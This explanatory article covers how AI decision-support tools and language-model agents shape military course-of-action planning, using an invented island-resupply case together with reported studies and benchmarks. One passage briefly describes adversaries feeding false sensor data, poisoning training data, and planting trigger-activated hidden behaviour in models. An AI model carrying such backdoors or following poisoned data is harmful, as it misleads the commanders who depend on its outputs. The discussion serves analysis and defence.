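# How AI tools generate courses of action in military campaign planning and shape the questions planners ask

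## How military staffs develop courses of action

A course of action (COA) is one possible way to carry out a military mission, described in enough detail that a commander can compare it with other ways. Producing courses of action is the main work of a planning staff. Its officers, called planners, establish the task, think of several ways to do it, test them, and present a few to the commander, who picks one. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence for parts of this work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network. According to the American defence outlet War on the Rocks, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns the results into options for commanders within seconds. The effect of such software on a plan depends on where it enters the staff's work, which follows a standard sequence of steps.

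### The level of the campaign

Military thinkers divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, a government decides what it wants and what it will risk to get it. At the tactical level, units fight or carry out tasks such as escorting and unloading ships. The operational level lies between the two and is where commanders plan and run campaigns, according to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026). A campaign is a series of related military operations meant to achieve a strategic result in a given region and period.

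Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, describes the middle level as an interface that works vertically, between strategy and tactics, and horizontally, with ministries, allied forces and aid organisations. Choices at this level affect one another, so a commander who reinforces one line of effort may win there and run out of strength elsewhere. Denzel (2026), a campaign planner at US Forces Japan, argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* that the hard part is deciding which of several competing objectives matters most, a judgement nobody can prove correct in advance.

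An invented case will make the process easier to follow. An allied island has lost its main port. It needs 1,000 tonnes of supplies a day for 60 days, or 60,000 tonnes in all. Four kinds of plan are possible:

- a sea convoy to a smaller port
- an airlift
- repairing the main port first
- a relief corridor, negotiated with the adversary

The campaign planner has to connect tactical questions, such as how a frigate should protect a freighter, to strategic ones, such as how much risk of a wider war the allies will accept for the island's sake.

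### From the task to the order

Staffs exist because no commander can absorb everything that bears on a decision like this. As War on the Rocks explains, each section of an army headquarters holds part of the information and keeps a "running estimate", a constantly updated judgement of how things stand in its own field and what that means for the commander. To work on a particular problem, the headquarters forms a temporary group of officers from these sections, which include operations, intelligence, logistics and communications. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) uses the American name for this group, the operational planning team. NATO's equivalent is the joint operations planning group, where "joint" means that more than one service, such as the army and the navy, takes part.

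Joint Publication 5-0 is the US manual for this work, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* lists it as the keystone document for joint planning. More specialised guides, such as the US Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026), supplement the joint and service manuals. The US joint planning process has seven steps, and NATO's process follows the same order.

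The process starts with planning initiation. A higher headquarters sends down a directive, the planning group assembles, and the staff begins to study who the actors are, what each of them wants, and what the adversary might do. The staff then identifies the adversary's most likely and most dangerous moves. The commander issues initial guidance, including known limits and key timings, and warns subordinate commands that work is coming. When headquarters plan one after another, NATO's rule of thumb is that each should use no more than a third of the available time to reach its commander's decisions, because the levels below need the rest. With nine days until the first cargo must leave for the island, the headquarters has at most three days.

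The staff next carries out mission analysis, working out what the task really is, what limits it and what is still unknown. NATO planners do part of this in three columns, headed factor, deduction and conclusion. The worked example in their doctrine is a seaport. The factor is the port's limited capacity, and the deduction is that large, heavy forces cannot deploy through it quickly. The conclusions are to send engineers and port troops ahead to enlarge the capacity, arrange the use of the port with the host nation and others, and have alternatives ready.

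The same method works on the island. Suppose the smaller port can unload 600 tonnes a day. A convoy alone would leave the island 400 tonnes short every day, or 24,000 tonnes over the period. A planner might conclude that the port needs more cranes, or that aircraft must carry the difference. Or the planner might reconsider whether the island needs all 1,000 tonnes a day.

NATO treats this analysis as critical to setting the "realm of the possible" within which the staff then looks for solutions. That makes it the step that most affects which options a commander eventually sees. The analysis produces a problem frame, an account of what the problem is, which determines what facts, questions and solutions count as relevant. A staff that writes down "move 1,000 tonnes a day past a hostile navy" will spend the next week working on escorts, while one that writes "keep the island supplied" may think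 of the relief corridor.

During mission analysis, the staff also decides what to assume and what to find out. Planners fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions, which under NATO's rules must be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. They may not assume away a critical problem, for instance by supposing that the adversary's submarines will stay in port. Each assumption may create a risk, and one that turns out false calls for a branch, a prepared variation of the plan. The most important open questions become the "commander's critical information requirements", which direct what intelligence staffs look for. The staff may propose these requirements, but only the commander can approve them. Mission analysis ends with the commander's guidance to the planners and a first statement of intent.

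Planners then develop courses of action. Each must state which forces do what, where, when and why. In the next step, analysis, the staff checks each course of action in detail and wargames it. Officers play it turn by turn against the enemy's likely reactions to find its weaknesses, ideally testing it against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy plan. According to NATO, planners should treat the results as data points about risk and opportunity, since a wargame does not validate or invalidate a course of action.

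The staff then compares the courses of action using selection criteria the commander has already issued, such as speed or risk to shipping. It applies the same criteria with the same weights to each one. The commander decides how the staff expresses the result, and NATO allows prose, labels such as good, medium and bad, numerical scores, or a simple ranking. The planners then recommend the course of action with the best chance of success at an acceptable cost and risk.

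The commander may accept a course of action whole, modify it, merge two or more, or tell the staff to develop a new one. On the island, an obvious merger would send 600 tonnes a day by sea and 400 by air. NATO expects the commander to explain the choice and its risks. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff treat joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as paramount in all situations.

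In the last step, the staff turns the decision into a concept of operations, which briefly states what the commander means to achieve and how, and then into a full plan or order. The staff sends the concept to the higher commander for approval while subordinate headquarters start planning their own parts. The staff keeps revising the plan as the situation changes.

### Five tests for a course of action

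A US staff screens its courses of action before wargaming them. American doctrine sets five tests, and the staff drops or revises any course of action that fails one. Joint planners usually call the first test "adequate", while the Army prefers "suitable". The figures for the island are again invented.

| Test | What the staff asks | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate, or suitable | Would it accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance? | A convoy that lands 600 tonnes a day fails by itself, however safely it sails. |
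| Feasible | Can the force do it with the time, space and resources it has? | At 40 tonnes a flight, an airlift needs 25 landings a day for 60 days. |
| Acceptable | Is the likely gain worth the cost and risk? | Warships that escort the convoy may leave another coast open. |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ enough from the other courses of action? | Two convoys on slightly different routes count as one idea. |
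| Complete | Does it cover who, what, where, when, why and how? | "Repair the port first" must explain how the island lives until the port reopens. |

The relief corridor shows how much judgement these tests require. It might cost less than any other option and put fewer lives at risk, but it depends on the adversary's consent and on diplomats outside the commander's authority. During mission analysis, NATO asks planners to identify conditions like these, which are essential to success but beyond the commander's influence. A staff could keep the corridor as an option subject to those conditions. It could also reject the corridor as infeasible, or never write it down because negotiation looks like another department's job.

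Screening can remove a bad course of action, and the distinguishable test can expose two that are nearly the same, but none of the five tests would show that the staff had overlooked a whole kind of plan.

NATO uses "viable" to cover suitability, acceptability and feasibility together. Reports on planning software tend to use it more narrowly. War on the Rocks explains it essentially as whether a plan could work within operational constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force, which is close to feasibility alone. In this sense, an airlift with enough aircraft, fuel and runway is viable even if it leaves every other theatre without transport planes or the island needed something else.

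### Why only a few options reach the commander

The option set is the group of courses of action that reach the commander for decision, typically three. The number is small partly because wargaming each one takes work. Testing three courses of action against two enemy plans takes six wargames, while testing ten would take twenty, and the headquarters in the island case has three days for everything. NATO concedes that wargaming can require a lot of money, people and time even at the normal scale. The commander's attention is also limited. A decision briefing has to be detailed enough to make the choice clear but short enough to follow, which is difficult with a dozen plans.

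A short list of courses of action is not a fault in itself if the staff considered a wide range of possibilities before drawing it up. Chapa and Cantu describe two kinds of thinking that also appear in the Marine Corps' planning publications. Staffs use divergent thinking to develop new ideas and insights that widen the range of possible solutions, and convergent thinking to sort those ideas into coherent groups and work towards one solution. They alternate between the two throughout the process, but divergent thinking is easiest to see in mission analysis, where students at the Marine Corps' staff college also used a language model most. Convergent thinking predominates as the team develops and analyses its courses of action.

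The order matters because a staff that has narrowed its options has difficulty widening them again. A commander who dislikes all three options can ask for a fourth, but by then the staff has used up most of its time. It will also develop the fourth from the same understanding of the problem unless somebody reopens the mission analysis.

### Where AI enters the process

AI can perform four functions in this sequence. First, it can find patterns in intelligence, which feeds the running estimates. For example, software might detect from ship-tracking data that patrol boats gather in a certain strait every few days. Second, it can frame the problem. Denzel and other planners at US Forces Japan have used language models in live planning to synthesise material, draft text and recast the problem in different ways. Third, it can generate options, such as a set of convoy schedules or an outline of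 all four kinds of plan for the island. Fourth, it can evaluate those options by simulating likely losses or scoring each one against the commander's criteria.

Some of the software that does these jobs searches through possible schedules or routes by calculation and contains no language model. Other tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text, mainly by predicting what comes next, and produces text in answer to a prompt. In August 2026 the Pentagon added one such product, ChatGPT Mil, to its GenAI.mil platform for planning and logistics work that involves many documents, according to War on the Rocks. An LLM can draft a problem statement or an airlift plan in seconds, and current models handle the arithmetic well. Missing facts are a bigger danger than arithmetic errors. If nobody has supplied the latest survey of the smaller port, the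 model may produce a plausible figure with no basis.

An AI agent is a model that uses data sources and other software to carry out a task in several steps. It might look up the port's capacity, run a scheduling program, read the result, change the number of ships and run the program again. Military Strategy Magazine describes "agentic" staff processing as letting machines make staff decisions autonomously in pursuit of an objective. An agent can therefore perform several of the four functions in sequence before a planner looks at the result. If it was told to schedule convoys, it may return an excellent set of convoys, but the airlift, the port repair and the corridor will have dropped out before anyone tested them.

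## How AI finds patterns in intelligence and decides what planners see

Before a planning group can analyse its mission, it needs to know where the ships are, which ports are open and what the adversary has been doing. Staff sections used to compile this information by hand from reports, maps and slides. American headquarters now do a growing share of this work in one program, Maven Smart System, so software has often sorted the information in several stages before any planner reads it.

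### From sensor feed to running estimate

Maven belongs to a class of decision-support tools that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) define in *Beyond Targeting*. These tools take in and organise data, generate information for each user's job, let users build their own displays, automate routine steps, share their contents, and connect to older military systems. Both authors write for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

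The data these tools ingest can include radar reports, imagery, weather, fuel and ammunition records, orders, briefings and social media. Palantir, which develops Maven, has shown it drawing on more than 150 sources in public demonstrations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

The software then connects these records to things in the world using an "ontology", a structured database whose entries stand for objects such as a ship, a port or a battalion, each with properties and links to other objects. Suppose a radar contact, a transponder signal and a line in an analyst's report all concern one patrol boat near the island. The software compares times, positions and descriptions, and attaches all three to a single entry. A bad match can create two entries for one boat or combine two boats in one entry. The database's design also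 matters, because if nobody created a field for the condition of a port's cranes, a report of a broken crane may remain in the system as loose text and never change the port's listed capacity.

For images, a detection model finds that something is present, and a classification model gives it a label and usually a score. Maven's computer vision models were trained on millions of labelled images. On the screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and areas that commanders have ruled out for strikes.

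The software alerts analysts to only some of these results. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a congressional subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven's original purpose was to provide such alerts. In 2017 analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and engineers wanted software to point them to the moments worth their attention. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) includes unusual ship movements among the things such tools can look for. Somebody has to choose the threshold for each alert. Setting it too low overwhelms analysts with false alarms, while setting it too high leaves them unaware of real changes.

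In the island case, software might search 40 days of transponder data, find that patrol boats gathered in the northern strait every fourth day, ten times in all, and raise an alert. A language model can then turn the alert and related reports into a paragraph. This kind of text processing already happens on a large scale. Maven takes in about six million pages a day, according to officials cited by Terrill in Military Times, and the Marine Corps has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application.

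The paragraph ends up in the intelligence section's running estimate. Software can keep the factual part of that estimate, such as the boats' positions, current to the minute. Whether the boats are gathering to prepare for a blockade, to carry out routine training or to change crews is a matter of interpretation, and a fluent summary can make it hard to tell that interpretation from what was observed.

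### What is known about Maven

By Stanley's account, the video models worked but helped little while analysts were still switching between eight disconnected screens. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir built the wider platform that followed. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that by 2022 the corps was doing with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The two organisations were almost twenty years apart, so the comparison cannot isolate what the software contributed, though a hundredfold difference is hard to explain by other changes alone.

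Maven had about 20,000 active users in 2025. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves. NATO bought a version in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, though Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Poland has since signed a contract, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). These figures show demand for Maven, but they don't distinguish users who plan campaigns with it from those who only look at its map.

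The war with Iran, which the United States calls Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026 and gave Maven its largest test. Stanley credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. In testimony, he said it had cut targeting timelines from days to seconds and the time to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours, but he defined neither measure. The official figures measure speed and the number of targets struck, but not how often the system's information was right.

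Outside evidence is thinner. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. In March, however, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) described Maven's exact use as unclear. Even Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have studied Maven closely, rely on news stories and military statements for information about its role in this war.

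The best-documented failure is the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day. Klare puts the deaths at more than 170, most of them students; The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Citing the Los Angeles Times, The Decoder reports that investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working from outdated information. On that account, the strike is poor evidence that an AI model misread an image, but good evidence that a military can have a decisive fact and still leave it out of the information people act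 on. Faster systems can make this problem worse by spreading outdated records more quickly.

Maven is now used for more than targeting, so such gaps are a problem for campaign planners too. According to ExecutiveGov, Stanley has described new uses in logistics, supply chains, readiness, budgeting, modelling and simulation, and says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. US European Command has used it to replace its old common operating picture, the shared map of where forces are. During the Iran war, Stanley's office also connected logistics and personnel databases. Yet in September he told the conference that the department was still "not good at" understanding its whole data architecture or integrating its supply chains.

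According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the US military has become much better over two decades at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own units almost instantly. It has made little progress in sharing routine facts, such as how much ammunition a depot holds, which trucks have drivers, or whether a pilot is qualified to use a particular weapon. Small units keep these facts in their own spreadsheets and slides and often guard them, and the supply reports they send up have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A planner may therefore find detailed, current information about the enemy but only patchy information about what friendly forces can do.

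### Agent Network

With Maven alone, a user generally has to start the search, whereas Agent Network is meant to scan continuously and present options unprompted. In a January strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, described the network's range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. MeriTalk reports that the network will recommend courses of action and will start with military decision-making and predictive targeting.

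The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. It credits earlier work by Palantir and by Lumbra, a company that makes software for coordinating agents. It states that the agents will not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders will stay in charge of every decision. The department promised rigorous testing but released no results with the announcement, so the claim that options will arrive "within seconds" describes an intended capability.

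*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an invented case in which analysts receive a ranked list of options, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. When an analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area, the system generates a new set. The ranking and the limits on forces have already removed possibilities by the time an officer starts to choose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such tools shape a decision before a human takes part in it. This objection applies even if a commander approves every action.

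Some also doubt that the agents will work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it must fail on tasks that need more. That limit matters less for an agent that can hand a scheduling problem to a separate program and read the answer. The article also reports a more practical concern from a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project, who called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge. By May, Stanley's office had deployed more than 60,000 agents through a different platform, GenAI.mil. If one of them drops a source from its nightly search, a planning staff may have no way of noticing.

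### How the picture goes wrong

Models of this kind learn from past examples, and a new war may not resemble them. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the buildings and landscape look different. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a similar problem for a model that learned to find tanks in European or winter scenes and then has to find them in a desert. Changes in human behaviour can also make models unreliable. In 2020, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail because the pandemic changed people's habits.

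A model that tracks shipping near the island could have the same problem. If it learned what was normal from peacetime traffic, it might flag almost everything once freighters were taking long detours and fishing boats were staying in harbour. If analysts then raised the threshold to reduce the number of alerts, the model might miss the few movements that mattered.

Confidence scores can mislead planners in a less visible way. A model calculates a score from the data it received, so the score does not account for reports that never arrived. Image classifiers can also give a wrong label a high score, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that operators generally lack tools to warn them when an output is likely to be wrong.

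Suppose the island's planners read that there is a 90 per cent chance of a clear strait two days after a gathering. That figure is based on only ten occasions, and the system recorded no patrol boat in the strait on nine of them. Even if the occasions were independent and the adversary's habits stayed the same, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. With 900 clear days out of 1,000, it would run from about 88 to 92. The system also relies on transponders, which crews can switch off, so a strait recorded as clear may not have been. This is a more serious problem than the small sample, and more data of the same kind would narrow the interval without solving it.

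Probasco and colleagues propose better wording for such results. A system could report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators, instead of giving a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. On the island, the screen would read, "On nine of ten past occasions, there was no transponder signal from a patrol boat." This wording is clumsier, but an officer can immediately ask about boats without signals.

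An adversary can also create false patterns deliberately. A decoy vehicle with the right shape and heat may score highly because it resembles the training images. At sea, a crew can broadcast a false position, or patrol boats can keep to a four-day rhythm until the convoy sails and then break it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call feeding false sensor data to a working system "adversarial manipulation". They distinguish it from data poisoning, where an enemy corrupts a model's training data, and from hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have produced these failures in experiments with advanced models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe their effect on military operations as plausible but cite no documented battlefield cases.

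Combining sensors is the obvious defence against false signals. If a ship's transponder places it in harbour while radar shows it in the strait, the mismatch exposes the false report. But this works only if the sensors are independent. If one false transponder signal enters through a commercial feed, an allied database and an intelligence summary, a system that doesn't check whether reports share a source will count it as three confirmations.

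### Judging when to rely on the tool

In 2025, CSET published a framework to help commanders judge such tools before using them. It builds on *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* and covers scope, data and how people and machines interact.

Scope means the set of tasks a tool is suited to. CSET prefers a well-defined set and advises extra caution wherever a tool predicts human choices, since no amount of computing will remove all uncertainty about what an enemy will do. On data, a commander should ask whether the evidence is good enough to support the conclusion, whether it over-represents some places or groups, and whether there are enough cases. Observations can be scarce because combat is rare compared with weather and adversaries hide their most valuable equipment. CSET thinks traditional intelligence analysis may serve better in those situations. The questions about people include whether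 users expect too much of a language model because its prose sounds confident, and whether they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. An organisation can add to the danger by cutting staff or time because the software seems easy to use.

The framework gives different answers for different questions about the same strait:

| Question for the tool | What the answer rests on | Reasonable reliance |
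|---|---|---|
| How long does a freighter at 12 knots need to cross the strait? | Distance and speed | High, if the route is right |
| Where were the patrol boats at noon yesterday? | Transponders, radar and images | Fairly high where independent sensors agree |
| Will the strait be clear two days after the next gathering? | Ten past occasions and the adversary's habits | Low; useful as a prompt for more surveillance |
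| Would the adversary fire on a relief convoy? | Political choices with few precedents | Very low; a matter for human judgement |

CSET also recommends that commanders set conditions for when a unit may use a tool, train and qualify its operators, certify units repeatedly, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and record failures. These steps are sensible, but the framework sets no threshold for passing a tool, so two careful staffs could apply it to the same tool and disagree. The framework is harder to apply to Agent Network, which is meant to cover everything from campaign planning to strikes, because a staff would have to judge each task separately.

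### What the island's planners would see

When the planning group first meets, the intelligence estimate opens with the four-day pattern, a map showing the strait in red, and a suggested departure time for a convoy. All of this may be accurate. The planners naturally begin to discuss which day to sail.

The shipping data omits several other facts that matter at least as much. One of the smaller port's two cranes broke last week, which the harbourmaster has noted in a spreadsheet. If that halves the port's capacity to 300 tonnes a day, it can unload only 18,000 of the required 60,000 tonnes in 60 days, whatever day the ships leave. A transport squadron has crews who can land on the island's short runway, but their qualifications are in the squadron's own files. The island's warehouses hold more flour than anyone at headquarters realises, so the daily requirement may be too high. A diplomat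 has reported in a cable that the adversary might let food and medicine through, but the cable is on a network that Maven cannot reach.

These facts are relevant to the port, the airlift, the size of the task and the relief corridor. Only the convoy has a continuous data feed, so it looks like the best-understood plan before anyone has compared it with another. This can happen without anyone programming the software to favour convoys, because the software had 40 days of ship positions but no record of the crane, and nothing alerts planners when a record is missing.

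Part of the remedy is to show planners what information is missing. The display could show the port's 600 tonnes with the date of the last survey and the name of the person who can confirm the figure, and the strait's "clear" days with the number of hours radar covered the water. The logistics section could add a line to its running estimate for each fact it expected to have but lacks, and the planning group could propose the most important of these as information requirements for the commander to approve.

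## How AI drafts the problem statement and steers planners' questions

Mission analysis ends in a written statement of the problem and the mission, and every later step has to fit that statement. Writing it should therefore expose any solution planners have assumed too early, as when the island's planners were discussing which day to sail before anyone had decided to use ships. Language models now draft these statements in exercises and in some working headquarters. The draft depends on the planner's request, the headings in the tool's instructions and the manuals in its reference library. Once planners have read the draft, it also affects what they ask next.

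### Two questions about one island

Suppose two planners load the same documents into a model. One asks, "How do we get a convoy through?" and the other asks, "How do we keep the island supplied?" The convoy question will probably produce a competent plan for routes, escorts and sailing dates. The supply question leaves the means open, so the answer can include plans that don't use ships.

| Plan | "How do we get a convoy through?" | "How do we keep the island supplied?" |
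|---|---|---|
| Convoy to the smaller port | The only plan | One source of supply, worth 600 tonnes a day at best |
| Airlift | Ruled out, except as air cover for the ships | Possible; could carry the missing 400 tonnes |
| Repairing the main port | Ruled out, because the question ends when the ships arrive | Possible, if something feeds the island meanwhile |
| Relief corridor | Ruled out, unless somebody reads "get through" to include asking permission | Possible, if the adversary consents |
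| Shipping less than 1,000 tonnes a day | Ruled out, because the question takes the cargo as given | Possible, once somebody has counted the flour |

The supply question also leaves out some options. Planners who start from it assume that the islanders will stay and that the hostile navy will remain a threat, so they rule out evacuating people or putting pressure on the adversary somewhere else. The question also takes longer to answer, and this headquarters has three days. If the higher commander has ordered the staff to escort a convoy, they can't substitute a broader task without going back to ask what the convoy is for.

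The choice of question also affects the evaluation criteria. A staff working on the convoy might score plans by the share of ships that arrive safely, and a convoy that loses one ship in twenty would score 95 per cent. If the criterion were the share of the island's daily need that gets ashore, the same convoy would score 60 per cent, or 30 per cent with the broken crane. An airlift would have no score on the first measure.

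People framed problems badly long before they had software, and models do not reliably catch the error, although a capable one given the port survey might well point out that the convoy falls short. *FramingQA* (2026) measured how nine open models responded to slanted questions in law, medicine, finance and robot simulations. The researchers kept the facts the same but slanted the question's wording, put a slanted premise before a neutral question, or did both. Models that scored well on individual versions of a question could still change their answers between versions. The largest model had 70 billion parameters and none of the questions was military, so the result is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in the tools headquarters use.

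### The mission-analysis experiment at the Army's staff college

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment in which the US Army's Command and General Staff College tested how much of this drafting a tool can take over. Fourteen students did mission analysis in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two other students built AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform to produce a parallel briefing.

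The lead agent read the scenario documents, doctrine manuals and commander's guidance, and listed facts, assumptions, constraints, tasks and risks. An intelligence agent described the terrain and the enemy, working only from the basic order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine. Another agent combined their output into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and proposed evaluation criteria. The last agent made the slides without access to the original documents, so it could not restore a fact that the earlier agents had dropped. In the island case, an omission by the lead agent could have kept the broken crane out of the briefing.

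The human staff took about 5 hours, although the times given for analysis, slides and rehearsal add up to 5.5. The AI team took 2 hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. The difference in labour is much larger, roughly 70 person-hours against 4. But some of those 70 hours may have been well spent. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) argue that if planning is valuable to the people who do it, removing them from key parts of the process reduces the benefit.

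The experimenters rated the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent when they excluded slides that depended on visuals. The intelligence section scored only 30 per cent because its agent could describe a map but not draw one. That weakness is probably dated, since the agents ran on equivalents of GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. The experimenters also found the AI's problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'.

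These scores should be treated with caution because the experimenters scored their own work on one case and defined 100 per cent as an exact match with the human products. A question that both teams missed therefore does not lower the score, while a better account of the problem could count as a mismatch. Clarity is also a weak test of a problem statement. "Move 1,000 tonnes a day past a hostile navy" is clear and concise, but it steers planners away from repairing the port or negotiating a relief corridor.

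The AI agents produced a polished briefing that lacked risk assessments, and the experimenters traced the gap to the agents' instructions. The experimenters had used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write those instructions as a precaution against bias, but this did not prevent the omission.

### Headings and what goes under them

Staffs can fix an omission like this by adding a heading, and they are starting to build libraries of reusable instructions. In another staff-college exercise, a wargame described in Small Wars Journal (2026), the organisers supplied prompts they had validated and templates that put results such as damage assessments into tables. Templates make planners less likely to forget a topic, but they also fix the list of topics in advance.

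*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) includes some of the instructions that one student group at the college gave to Claude. One file, for planning intelligence collection, specifies a workbook with three main sheets, lists four American manuals as references, and requires Claude to ask for any missing information before it starts. The required questions cover the unit's size and name, the operation's name, and the commander's priority intelligence questions. These questions are sensible, but they take the commander's priorities as given. A group that wanted to know about patrol boats would get a thorough plan for watching them, but nothing in the file would prompt the group to ask about the flour.

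The group's general instructions were more open, telling Claude to ask for clarification when information was missing or contradictory and to recommend a better method or framework if one existed. The exercise was a choice among five possible enemy plans. After 40 reports, Claude gave one plan a probability of 60 to 65 per cent and its main rival 30 to 35 per cent. It then suggested that the enemy might be preparing to exploit success on either route, an explanation that did not fit any one of the five plans. The students gave more weight than Claude did to the bridging equipment on one of the routes. Noll and McConnell do not report who was right, and they had no comparison group, but the episode shows that a model does not always keep to a fixed list of answers.

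*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, gives some idea of how well models fill in the headings once they have them. It gave twenty models ten invented crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve planning documents. Some of the reports in the packets were unconfirmed, and some of the figures conflicted. The prompt named all twelve parts of mission analysis and asked for a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by planning experts.

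The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. The sixteen models in the main comparison did well on limits that the documents stated outright and badly on parts that required them to anticipate a decision. The table gives their average results for six of the twelve parts, with an invented example of what each part would need to include for the island.

| Part of mission analysis | Required items present | Example from the island |
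|---|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% | The first cargo must leave within nine days. |
| Restated mission | 55% | Deliver enough supplies for the island to hold out for 60 days. |
| Risk | 46% | Losing a frigate could widen the war. |
| Assumptions | 42% | The smaller port's remaining crane will keep working. |
| Objectives and evaluation criteria | 39% | Count tonnes landed as well as ships that arrive. |
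| Commander's information requirements | 31% | Would the adversary let food and medicine through? |

About 60 per cent of the failures on these requirements were outright omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent involved incorrect or unsupported content. In one scenario, a brief by Claude Opus 5 left out two important details in ways that a check for errors would not have caught. The documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners", although it cited the relevant passage three times. This would be little help to an officer who had to contact those governments. The brief also included the question of whether an aircraft carrier group would be available, but did not connect the answer to the decision that depended on it.

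Models also presented unsettled questions as settled. The requirements listed specific mistakes, such as presenting a moderately confident judgement as confirmed fact, and each brief contained about four of them. In the section on known facts, models made the listed mistake 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent across all sections. In the island example, such a mistake would turn "no transponder signal on nine of ten occasions" into "the strait is clear", and the planners would have no reason to ask for a radar search.

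The main gap in *MA-Bench* is that no human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so human planners might miss as much as the models or more. The word limit also lowered the models' scores somewhat. Without it, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.078 higher on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference. When four trained planners graded a sample of the same items, their agreement was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, a company that sells planning software to the military, though their results would do little to promote it.

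### Who turns to the tool

The benchmark gave every model a full packet and a standard prompt, whereas officers in a real planning group choose when to use a tool and what to ask it. The Marine Command and Staff College held five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year and gave a few students access to a language model in four of them. Chapa and Cantu drew on student surveys and the vendor's usage data.

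Students used the model most during mission analysis, when a different question can still change the whole plan. They were also more likely to consult it outside their own field. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when assigned as a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities, and those who consulted the model often found its answers redundant.

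This pattern makes sense because beginners gain more from general knowledge than experts do. It also means the officers who relied on the tool most were often the least able to see what it had missed. An artillery officer planning supplies for the island might accept a figure of 600 tonnes a day for the port, while an experienced logistics officer would ask when somebody last inspected the cranes.

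When students wanted to resolve a question or improve a product, they often turned to one another instead of the tool. Chapa and Cantu see this as a reason to redesign planning teams, with prepared prompts and set points at which a team must consult the model. But discussion among the students may have been enough. The exercises cannot show whether it was, because the college did not judge success by the quality of the plans. Students who kept using the model in later steps reported better answers, but they chose to do so and may have been more skilled or more enthusiastic from the start.

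Prepared prompts would help officers who do not know what to ask. But if every team used the same prompts, every team would start with the same questions, and anything the prompts left out would be missing from every plan.

### The doctrine inside the tool

A planning tool usually comes with a reference library, and the manuals in it supply concepts as well as facts. One of the most influential concepts is the centre of gravity, which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz introduced. It is the main source of an enemy's strength, which a force must defeat to win. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the concept appears in the doctrine of the United States, Britain, Australia, France, Israel and NATO. It will therefore appear repeatedly in the text a model draws from their manuals.

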